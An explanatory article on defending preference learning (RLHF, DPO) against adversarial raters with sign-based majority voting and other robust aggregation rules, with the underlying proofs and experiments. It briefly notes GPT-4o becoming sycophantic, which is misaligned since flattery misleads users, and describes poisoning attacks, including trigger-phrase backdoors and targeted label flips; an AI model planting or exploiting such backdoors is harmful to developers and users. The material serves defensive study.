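# Sign-Based Aggregation for Preference Learning with Adversarial Raters

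## How raters shape a model, and how they can corrupt it

Preference learning is a stage of AI training in which raters compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the answers the raters prefer. A rater can be a person, a user account or another AI model. Sign-based aggregation combines contributions from many participants by keeping only the direction of each one, plus or minus, and following the majority. The method comes from distributed computing, where many machines train one model together and some may fail or misbehave. Raters can do the same, so the method is also a candidate defence for preference learning. How well it could work depends on how a single judgment changes a model.

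### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, the language model writes two responses, and a rater picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label marking the better one make up one comparison. Rating interfaces often collect finer grades, such as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce these to a binary label before training. The rater only judges which response is better, so the winner can still be wrong, and sometimes both responses are.

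To learn from these labels, a developer needs some assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

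where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. So the model expects honest raters to pick the lower-scoring response now and then, and one odd label is poor evidence of bad faith.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each response. Training minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the data. For a comparison in which the rater chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss is

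$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. If the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 3, the loss is about 0.05. If it puts the chosen response behind by 3, the loss is about 3.05.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No rater looks at these new responses, so a mistake the reward model learned from a few bad comparisons can spread to prompts that no rater saw.

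Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the reinforcement learning problem just described and wrote down its exact solution: the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales, where the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty. Running that equation backwards gives the score in terms of probabilities. It equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

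$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big),$$

where $\hat r_w$ is the value of $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the chosen response and $\hat r_l$ is its value for the rejected one.

This is the reward-model loss with scores computed from the language model's own probabilities, so under DPO a rater's label affects the language model directly.

### How a label moves the parameters

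Both losses change a model through gradients. A gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A positive entry means that lowering the parameter reduces the loss, and a negative entry means that raising it does. Training takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g,$$

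where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each comparison in a batch and steps along the average. A sign vote would replace that average.

For a single comparison, the DPO gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

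with $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ as in the loss. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is a weight. It is close to 1 when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to 0 when the model already agrees with the label.

A label flip reports the opposite of the honest preference, which swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$. This reverses the push and also changes its weight. If the model already gives the right ordering a probability of 90%, an honest label pushes with weight 0.1 and a flipped label pushes the other way with weight 0.9, so it takes nine honest labels to cancel one flip. If honest raters all agreed on this pair and an attacker flipped one label in ten, training on the pair alone would settle at exactly 90%. The model would still favor the right response, but with a lower probability than it would without the flips. The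 order would change only if flips made up more than half of the labels.

Some comparisons matter more than others. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analysed a simplified version of DPO in which a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. In this version, flipping a comparison's label shifts its gradient by the same amount throughout training, $\beta v$, where $v$ is the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected response. An attacker with a limited number of flips could therefore work out before training which pairs offer the largest shifts, and so could a defender. Large language models don't have fixed features, so the exact result doesn't apply to them, but an attacker who can choose among pairs still has an advantage over one who flips at random.

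### Kinds of bad rater

A careless rater clicks without reading. If the clicks are random, the errors fall on both sides and tend to cancel in a large dataset, though they weaken the signal. Careless errors can also be systematic. A rater in a hurry may favour the longer response, or the one with the better opening line, and these biases add up across raters even when they don't coordinate.

A blind inverter judges each pair as well as it can and then reports the opposite. Because it doesn't know the right answer, it sometimes misjudges a pair and so reports the correct label. If honest raters are right 80% of the time, a blind inverter of the same ability gives the right label 20% of the time, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin.

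An omniscient adversary knows the right answer and the honest votes, and can collude with others. It never gives a correct label by accident, and it can choose to lie only on pairs where honest raters are nearly tied and a few votes decide the outcome. Probably no real rater knows this much, although one person running many accounts can at least collude. The omniscient adversary is useful mainly as a worst case, since a guarantee that holds against it also holds against adversaries that know less but can take the same actions. Researchers in distributed computing make a similar assumption about a Byzantine participant, which may send anything.

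Strategic raters want to make the model suit them, not to damage it. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a rater who labels according to made-up preferences because the resulting model will serve their real ones better. For instance, a rater with a mild political leaning might label as though it were strong. Each label may look reasonable, and the rater may label honestly on every topic they don't care about.

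The harm a bad rater can do also depends on what they control. In the setting that Kleine Buening and colleagues study, each rater receives a fixed set of examples and supplies only the labels. Yang and colleagues likewise let their attacker only flip labels, up to a set number. Many real raters control more. In one of Anthropic's early rating interfaces, which Lambert reproduces, the rater converses with the model and so writes the prompts as well as supplying the labels. Users of a chatbot do the same. A company that sells finished datasets, or a volunteer who contributes to a public one, may supply the responses too.

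Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied an attacker who controlled prompts. The attacker added a fixed trigger phrase to some prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected responses for those prompts only, aiming to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the phrase. Control over prompts is a serious problem for any voting scheme. A rater who can only label may be judging the same pairs as other people, who can outvote them, but one who writes prompts can create comparisons that nobody else will see.

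### Three places to vote

A developer can combine raters by having several of them judge the same comparison and training only on the majority label. This label vote is simple, but the developer has to pay for several judgments of each comparison. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt.

The developer can also apply majority voting to gradients, by computing a gradient from each rater's comparisons and taking the majority sign for each parameter. Raters then no longer need to judge the same pairs, because any two comparisons produce gradients over the same parameters. It is harder to know whether those gradients agree often enough for the majority sign to be meaningful.

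The developer can also fit a separate model to each rater before combining anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm estimates a set of reward parameters for each rater, allows for the uncertainty in each estimate, and takes the median of each parameter across raters. Their reward models are linear with a known list of features, so each parameter means the same thing for every rater. The parameters of separately trained neural networks may not correspond in this way. The approach also needs enough comparisons from each rater to fit a model.

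All three methods avoid taking a plain average of what the raters send, because one dishonest rater can shift it a long way. If five raters each send a value for the same parameter and one sends −100 instead of an honest 5, the average falls by 21.

| Values from five raters | Mean | Median | Majority sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | plus |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, −100 | −18 | 2 | plus |

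One rater has moved the mean from 3 to −18, and could have moved it any distance with a large enough number. The median, the middle value after sorting, falls from 3 to 2 and would still be 2 if the liar had sent minus a million. The majority sign doesn't change. It counts −100 and −0.1 as the same vote, which limits what a liar can do but also loses the difference between an honest 1 and an honest 4. If three of the five raters send −100, the median becomes −100 and the majority sign becomes negative.

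This contrast matters less for labels than for the other two kinds of vote. A label has only two values, so a rater can't exaggerate within one, and the average of +1 and −1 labels always has the same sign as the majority. A rater can still exaggerate by submitting many comparisons, by choosing pairs that produce large gradients, or by labeling so consistently in one direction that a model fitted to their data alone ends up with extreme parameters.

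### Where raters still matter in 2026

According to Lambert, paid professional workers generate the preference datasets for the most popular language models, usually through vendors who deliver the data in weekly batches. A typical contract might run for six weeks. Developers therefore often know these raters through the vendor, which may be the only party able to check who they are.

Of all the sources of ratings, product users are the most open. A chatbot may show two answers and ask which is better, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Some companies use these signals only to evaluate models, but others train on them. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models how to behave. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, it wrote that its update of 25 April 2025 had added this data as a reward signal. The update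 involved no attack, but OpenAI's early assessment was that this change, together with several others, may have helped make the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and flatter them.

AI judges are much cheaper, at under a cent per judgment by Lambert's estimate. Some developers give the judge a list of written principles and ask which response follows them better, which Anthropic introduced as constitutional AI. Others have it grade responses against a checklist, or rubric, written for each prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. Majority voting is good at removing noise but can't correct an error that every voter shares, so a hundred copies of a judge that favours its own writing style will mostly cast the same mistaken vote.

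A growing part of training uses no preference raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this pipeline has no outside preference labels to poison, so an attacker would have to target the answer key or the tests instead. They attribute this advantage to one training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, but it comes from the automatic check. The same algorithm can also use scores from a reward model trained on raters' preferences, which an attacker could poison.

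Many recipes combine the two kinds of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its reasoning model R1 with a stage that mixed checkable problems and rewards from preference models. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of training on roughly ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. Preference data is still often used to train tone, style and other qualities that no program can mark right or wrong. The developers of the leading commercial models have not disclosed how much preference data they use or how much of it comes from people.

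## Majority voting on gradient signs: the algorithm and its guarantee

Sign voting began as a way to save bandwidth. When many machines train one model, they have to exchange gradients at every step, and for a large model this traffic can become the bottleneck. In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed that each machine send only the sign of each gradient entry, which takes one bit instead of 32, and that a majority vote decide the direction of each parameter's update. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model using the gradient on a random batch of data. Later that year, in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) proved that the vote also tolerates some kinds of misbehaving machines.

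### One round of the vote

Each machine, or worker, holds a full copy of the model and draws its own random batches of data. A round has four steps:

1. Every worker computes the gradient of the loss on its own batch.
2. It reduces each entry to a sign and sends the signs to a central server.
3. For each parameter, the server adds up the signs and sends back the sign of the total.
4. Every worker moves each parameter by a fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction that the vote favours.

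With $M$ workers, and $\tilde g_m$ for the gradient that worker $m$ computes, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} \operatorname{sign}(\tilde g_m)\Big).$$

The step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient or the margin of the vote. The server has to be honest. In preference learning, the developer would act as the server.

Suppose five workers train a model with three parameters. Worker E is a blind inverter that also multiplies its gradient by 100.

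| Worker | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| E, before tampering | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| E, after tampering | −70 | 50 | 10 |
| Average if E is honest | 0.74 | −0.26 | −0.06 |
| Average if E tampers | −13.4 | 9.84 | 1.96 |
| Vote if E tampers | plus, 4–1 | minus, 3–2 | plus, 3–2 |

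Worker E reverses the sign of the average for all three parameters, but the vote still gets parameters 1 and 2 right. With a step size of 0.0001, which Bernstein and colleagues suggest as a default, parameter 1 falls by that amount and parameter 2 rises by it. Parameter 3 moves the wrong way because the other four workers split evenly and E's flipped vote decides the outcome. Its honest average was only −0.06, so the mistake does little harm. The convergence proof depends on such mistakes happening mainly where the gradient is small.

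### How often an honest vote is wrong

The proof needs four assumptions:

- The loss can't fall below some value $f^*$.
- The loss is smooth, with a constant $L_i$ that limits how sharply it curves along parameter $i$.
- Each worker's gradient is an independent, unbiased estimate of the true gradient $g$, with variance at most $\sigma_i^2$ in entry $i$.
- The noise in each entry is unimodal and symmetric, meaning that it has a single peak and is as likely to push the estimate up by a given amount as down.

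The assumption of unbiased estimates means that all honest workers estimate the same gradient. This is natural for machines that sample from one dataset, but much less so for people with different tastes.

Symmetry is the unusual assumption. For training on a single machine, Bernstein and colleagues had done without it in the first paper, and relied on a proof that the machine gets a sign wrong with probability at most $\sigma_i/|g_i|$. That bound is empty whenever the noise is larger than the gradient. For majority voting, the same paper turned to symmetric, single-peaked noise, for which an inequality that Gauss published in 1823 gives a much better bound. Write $S_i = |g_i|/\sigma_i$ for the signal-to-noise ratio. Then

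$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \le \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{9S_i^2} & \text{if } S_i > \dfrac{2}{\sqrt3},\\[2ex] \dfrac12 - \dfrac{S_i}{2\sqrt3} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the gradient is three times the noise, a worker gets the sign wrong at most 2.5% of the time. The limit is 21% if they are equal and 47% if the gradient is a tenth of the noise. It stays below 50% as long as the true gradient isn't zero, so an honest worker is always at least slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

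The central limit theorem gives some reason to expect real gradient noise to be symmetric, since a worker's gradient is an average over a batch, and averages of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. Bernstein and colleagues also checked three randomly chosen parameters of ResNet-18, an image classifier, at three points early in training, and found distributions close to symmetric with one peak. Three parameters of one image model are weak evidence for language models. After about 40 passes through the data in the same training run, every gradient entry had a signal-to-noise ratio below $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.15, where the bound allows a single worker to get the sign wrong more than one time in six.

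Bernstein and colleagues give an example of how majority voting can fail without symmetry. Suppose a gradient entry is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is $0.1 \times 50 - 0.9 \times 1 = 4.1$, so the correct vote is plus, but each worker votes minus nine times out of ten. Adding workers makes the wrong result more likely. With five honest workers, the majority is wrong about 99% of the time.

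Larger batches help. If each worker averages seven draws before taking the sign, a single 50 makes the average positive, and the chance of drawing at least one is 52%. With 20 draws, it is 88%. Large enough batches can replace the symmetry assumption. This requirement could matter for preference learning, where one rater may supply only a few comparisons. DPO gradients could also be skewed, since a few pairs that the model ranks against the label can receive most of the weight.

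### The theorem and why it holds

Bernstein and colleagues prove their result for what they call blind multiplicative adversaries. Such an adversary is a worker that computes its gradient correctly, then multiplies each entry by a number it chose before seeing the gradient. It can enlarge the entries, randomize their signs, or invert their signs. Enlarging the entries has no effect because the server receives only signs. Of the other two, inversion does the most damage, since an honest vote is right at least half the time. The proof can therefore treat every adversary as one that inverts all its signs.

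Let a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of the workers be adversaries of this kind. Run the algorithm for $K$ rounds, with each worker averaging $K$ examples per round, so that it processes $N = K^2$ examples in all. For a suitable step size,

$$\bar G \le \frac{2}{N^{1/4}}\left(\sqrt{\|L\|_1 (f_0 - f^*)} + \frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\cdot\frac{\|\sigma\|_1}{\sqrt M}\right).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, $\bar G$ is the expected value of $\|g\|_1$ for the true gradient, averaged over all $K$ rounds, and $f_0$ is the starting loss. The right side shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so $\bar G$ must too.

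Adversaries affect the guarantee only through the factor $1/(1-2\alpha)$, which multiplies the noise term. The factor is 1 with no adversaries, 1.67 when they make up 20% of the workers, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. Adding workers can compensate, but the noise term shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. A group of 100 workers with 40 inverters has the same noise term as four honest workers.

The reason is that each inverter cancels, on average, one honest vote. Say an honest worker is right with probability $p = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, so an inverter is right with probability $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. The number of correct votes then has mean $\tfrac M2 + (1-2\alpha)M\varepsilon$ and variance $M(\tfrac14 - \varepsilon^2)$. Inverters pull the mean towards a tie and leave the spread unchanged. With 100 workers and $p = 0.6$, the figures are roughly as follows, counting a tie as a failure:

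| Inverters among 100 workers | Expected correct votes | Chance that the vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% |
| 20 | 56 | 13% |
| 40 | 52 | 38% |

To cover all cases at once, Bernstein and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall a given distance below its mean. Combined with the bound on a single worker's error, it gives

$$P(\text{vote wrong on parameter } i) \le \frac{1}{(1-2\alpha)\sqrt M\, S_i}.$$

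The rest of the proof tracks how much the loss falls each round. If every vote were right, one round would lower the loss by about $\eta\|g\|_1$, apart from a small correction for curvature. A wrong vote on parameter $i$ reduces that drop by $2\eta|g_i|$. Since $S_i = |g_i|/\sigma_i$, multiplying this reduction by the probability of a wrong vote cancels $|g_i|$, so the expected damage depends only on the noise. Wrong votes are likely only where the gradient is small, and there they have little effect, as with parameter 3 in the example. The loss can fall by at most $f_0 - f^*$ over the whole run, so the gradients can't stay large for long.

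This argument depends on the adversaries being blind, because blind inverters cast some correct votes by accident. Against omniscient adversaries, $\alpha$ must stay below $1 - 1/(2p)$, according to *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025). This bound is less than half unless honest workers are never wrong. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their class of adversaries is not the most general, and offer it as a model of network faults.

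The theorem also guarantees only that training approaches a critical point, where the gradient is zero and no small change to a single parameter gives an immediate improvement. The best possible model is at a critical point, but so are mediocre models in a shallow dip in the loss and models at a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Bernstein and colleagues say that they guarantee nothing about the quality of the point reached, and they cite earlier work showing that powerful adversaries may steer training towards bad critical points. A model trained on preferences could therefore converge as the theorem guarantees and still behave badly in some ways.

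### Three inverted machines out of seven

Bernstein and colleagues tested the vote on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training the image classifier ResNet-50 on seven cloud machines. They used Signum, a version of signSGD in which each worker votes with the sign of its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. The adversarial machines computed their signs correctly but sent the opposite ones.

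The network still learned with three of the seven machines (43%) inverted. The theorem's factor is 7 at that share. Training was slightly unstable at first because the researchers had tuned the settings for a run without adversaries, but lowering the step size fixed the instability. The theorem doesn't fully match the experiment, since it covers neither momentum nor small batches in the presence of adversaries. The researchers expected that it could be extended to small batches, but left that for later.

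With no adversaries, training by majority vote on 7 to 15 machines finished about 25% sooner than ordinary distributed SGD, but with slightly lower accuracy on test images.

### Rules that keep more than the sign

A sign vote is one of several replacements for averaging, which a single worker can manipulate. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a worker with access to the other gradients can make the average of $n$ gradients equal any vector $U$ by sending $nU$ minus the sum of the others. The same attack works on any fixed weighted sum in which every worker has nonzero weight.

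Krum picks one worker's gradient and discards the rest. If up to $f$ of the $n$ workers may be Byzantine, Krum scores each gradient by summing its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then chooses the one with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients. Both methods keep the relative sizes of the gradient entries, so a parameter that needs a large change gets a large update.

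The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. It keeps the size of a typical gradient entry, so steps shrink as training settles, whereas a sign vote's steps stay the same size until someone lowers $\eta$. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest, which keeps more of what the honest workers computed. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), if each machine holds $n$ examples, the trimmed mean's error is of order $\alpha/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt{nM}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adding machines shrinks only the second term, so reducing the error from a fixed share of adversaries requires more data on each machine.

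Centred clipping starts from a guess, usually the previous round's result, and subtracts it from each worker's gradient. It shortens any difference longer than a set limit, then adds the average difference to the guess. Every worker keeps some influence, and honest gradients within the limit pass through unchanged. In the experiments in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), centred clipping combined with momentum on each worker beat all the other rules tested, across a variety of attacks.

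Applied to the earlier example of 1, 2, 3, 4 and −100, where the honest average was 3, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | −18 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 2 |
| Krum, allowing for one bad worker | 2 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging four values | 2.5 |
| Centred clipping, from a guess of 3 with a limit of 2 | 2.2 |
| Majority sign | plus |

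(Krum's scores for 2 and 3 tie here, and the tie goes to the worker listed first.)

Practitioners long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum without a proof that it was robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They measure a rule by the worst possible ratio of its squared distance from the honest average to the variance among the honest gradients. With seven workers, two of them Byzantine, their results bound this ratio by 9.7 for Krum and 7.1 for Multi-Krum averaging five gradients, and no rule can get below 0.67. The ratio is unbounded for a sign vote, because its output is plus or minus 1 even when every honest worker sends something close to 0.001. A sign vote chooses a direction rather than estimating an average, so it needs a different kind of proof.

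Bernstein and colleagues compared the majority vote with Multi-Krum by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven workers. Some adversaries multiplied their gradients by −10, and others multiplied them by 10 and randomised the signs. To allow for $f$ adversaries among $n$ workers, Multi-Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so here it could allow for at most two. With more than two, it failed completely, while the majority vote got worse gradually.

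The comparison favours the vote because Multi-Krum has no guarantee against three adversaries out of seven, and the attackers were all of the blind kind that the vote's theorem covers. Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum for workers that see everyone's gradients and collude. But with seven workers and two adversaries, their proof requires the true gradient to be more than about seven times as large as the noise in a worker's whole gradient. In Bernstein and colleagues' measurements of ResNet-18, the ratio was below 1.15 for every entry later in training, so the proof wouldn't have applied there.

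### Sign-based training of language models

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, is a close relative of signSGD. It keeps a running average $m$ of each gradient entry and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the parameter in proportion to $m/\sqrt v$. With the averaging switched off, this becomes $g/\sqrt{g^2}$, which is just the sign of $g$. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, studied the case where both averages forget old gradients at the same rate. There the step can be written exactly as

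$$\frac{m}{\sqrt v} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(m)}{\sqrt{1+r}}, \qquad r = \frac{v - m^2}{m^2}.$$

Adam follows the sign of the momentum and takes shorter steps where recent gradients are less consistent. Zhou and colleagues found that a rescaled version of $r$ had a stable distribution throughout pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Replacing it with a constant turns Adam into Signum, with a step size about an eighth of Adam's at a common setting.

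Adam's resemblance to sign-based methods does not protect against bad raters. Ordinary training averages the gradients before Adam takes something like a sign, and by then one exaggerated gradient can already have flipped the sign of the average. Majority voting takes the sign of each gradient before combining them. In the five-worker example, the sign of the average was wrong for all three parameters, while the vote was wrong for one.

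It does suggest that language models can learn from signs, and Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, measured how well. They trained more than 1,300 small models and compared them by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At 160 million parameters, carefully tuned versions of each method scored as follows:

| Optimiser | Perplexity |
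|---|---|
| Adam | 21.9 |
| Signum | 23.2 |
| signSGD | 36.8 |
| SGD with momentum | 53.6 |

Signum closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam, but Adam could match Signum with three quarters of the training. Sign updates without momentum did much worse. SGD may have done poorly partly because of the batch size. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) found in *Is your batch size the problem?* that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam when batches are small. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, treats plain signSGD mainly as a conceptual baseline for language models rather than a standard training method.

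*When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Tao, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proved that signSGD has its largest advantage over SGD when the noise is concentrated in a few parameters. The noisy gradient entries dominate SGD's steps, while signSGD gives them no more weight than any others. In the extreme case, SGD needs *d* times as many gradient computations as signSGD, where *d* is the number of parameters.

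Signs also suit the low-precision arithmetic that developers use to cut costs. In *StoSignSGD*, Yu, Pan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 370 million parameters with 4-bit numbers. AdamW, the common variant of Adam, broke down at every model size, while sign-based methods remained stable.

Yu and colleagues also fixed a weakness of signSGD, which can fail to converge when the loss has kinks, as it does in many modern networks. The smoothness assumption in the 2018 theorem excludes such losses. Their method adds random noise to each gradient entry before taking its sign. The noise ranges, in either direction, up to the size of the largest gradient seen so far for that parameter, so large entries almost always keep their sign and small ones produce almost random votes. On the skewed example, with noise between −50 and 50, a gradient of 50 always produces a plus vote and a gradient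 of −1 produces one 49% of the time. Overall, 54% of votes are plus, so a large enough group of honest workers would now get the right answer, but the margin is so small that even a few adversaries could overturn it.

Muon, an optimiser that several developers now use to pretrain very large models, extends the idea of a sign from single numbers to whole matrices of parameters. It keeps the directions in which a gradient matrix acts and makes their strengths equal. *SignMuon* (Mishra, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a majority vote to Muon. Each worker computes a Muon direction from its own momentum and takes the sign of every entry, and the workers then adopt the majority sign for each entry. This method had the lowest loss of four voting methods in all nine combinations of model and dataset, in tests on eight GPUs with models of up to 1.56 billion parameters and 30 minutes of training per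 run. For the largest model on a collection of educational web pages, the loss was 5.60, against 7.23 for voting with plain signSGD.

So majority voting works on language models of moderate size, at least for short runs in which every machine follows the rules. But the guarantee behind SignMuon is weaker than the 2018 one. Mishra and colleagues assume that the final vote agrees well enough with the true gradient, whereas Bernstein and colleagues derived this agreement from the shape of the noise and the share of adversaries. The factor $1/(1-2\alpha)$ therefore doesn't carry over to the newer method without a new proof.

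## How large the honest majority must be

Honest participants need a larger majority to outvote omniscient adversaries than to outvote blind inverters, because blind inverters sometimes vote correctly by accident and omniscient adversaries never do. How much larger depends on how often the honest participants vote correctly.

### The limit for omniscient adversaries

Suppose an honest participant votes correctly with probability $p$, the sign accuracy, and a share $\alpha$ of participants are omniscient adversaries. The server counts only signs, so the worst an adversary can do to a single vote is to send the wrong one. Every correct vote then comes from an honest participant, and the expected share of correct votes is $(1-\alpha)p$. For a large group to get the right result, this share has to exceed one half:

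$$(1-\alpha)\,p > \tfrac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

*On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* proves that training still approaches a critical point under this condition, with essentially the same assumptions as the 2018 theorem. The proof also covers adversaries who lie only some of the time, since any truthful vote they cast adds to the correct total.

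The formula is easier to understand in terms of net votes. If 100 honest participants are right 75% of the time, they cast 75 correct votes and 25 wrong ones, a lead of 50. Fifty adversaries, one third of all 150 participants, can cancel that lead.

| Accuracy of honest participants ($p$) | Limit on omniscient adversaries | Honest participants needed per adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | more than 1.25 |
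| 0.75 | 33% | more than 2 |
| 0.65 | 23% | more than 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 17% | more than 5 |

The limit against blind inverters is one half for any $p$ above one half, because each inverter cancels only one honest vote on average. Participants who vote at random can't reverse the majority in a large vote, however many there are, as long as some honest participants remain. But they do lower the limit on omniscient adversaries, from 33% to 27% when $p = 0.75$ and a fifth of all participants vote at random.

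In gradient voting, $p$ differs between parameters and changes during training. It depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $S$, for which the same paper gives the bound

$$p \ge \frac12 + \frac{S}{2\sqrt{4+S^2}}.$$

At $S = 3$ this guarantees an accuracy of 0.92 and a limit of 45%. The limit is 31% at $S = 1$ and 5% at $S = 0.1$. Gradients shrink as training approaches a critical point, so a group of adversaries that was too small to win votes early on can start winning them later. Larger batches raise the limit. If each worker averages 100 examples instead of using one, the noise falls by a factor of ten, and an entry with $S = 0.1$ reaches $S = 1$.

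Staying just under the limit is expensive. The paper prints its convergence rate in two forms that don't match, with a constant that is four times too small, but following its derivation through gives this bound for $M$ workers:

$$P(\text{vote wrong on parameter } i) \le \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\big(p-\frac12\big)}{(1-\alpha)p-\frac12}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt M\,S_i}.$$

The first fraction is 1 when there are no adversaries. At $p = 0.75$, it rises to 2.2 with 20% adversaries, and offsetting that increase takes five times the original number of workers. With 30% adversaries, it rises to 8.4, and offsetting that takes 70 times the original number.

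### Tests with 27 workers

The researchers tried the attack on a small image classifier that 27 workers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The adversaries pooled their gradients, took the majority sign of each entry as their estimate of the true sign, and all sent the opposite sign.

| Examples per worker in each round | Result |
|---|---|
| 64 | Training failed with more than 33% adversaries |
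| 256 | Training failed with 48% |
| 512 | Training still worked with 48% |

The improvement with batch size fits the theory, but the 48% figure probably overstates how robust the vote is. It corresponds to 13 adversaries and 14 honest workers. By the formula, the honest workers would have to be right more than 96% of the time to outvote 13 omniscient adversaries. The adversaries here only estimated the gradient, so they sometimes voted correctly by mistake. A model can also keep learning when adversaries win the vote on parameters with small gradients. The researchers ran each setting once and used momentum and weight decay, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a toy problem with 1,000 parameters, they gave the adversaries the exact gradient, and batch size again affected whether training converged. They left open how much protection a sign vote loses in very large models.

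### Estimating the accuracy of raters

The same arithmetic applies to a label vote, where several raters judge one comparison. In this case, $p$ is the probability that an honest rater picks the response most honest raters would pick. On a question of taste there may be no right answer, and $p$ measures how one-sided honest opinion is. If honest raters split 60–40, $p = 0.6$ and adversaries can reverse the result with 17% of the votes.

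Developers can't observe $p$ directly, but they can measure how often two raters agree. Two independent raters of equal accuracy agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is $A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

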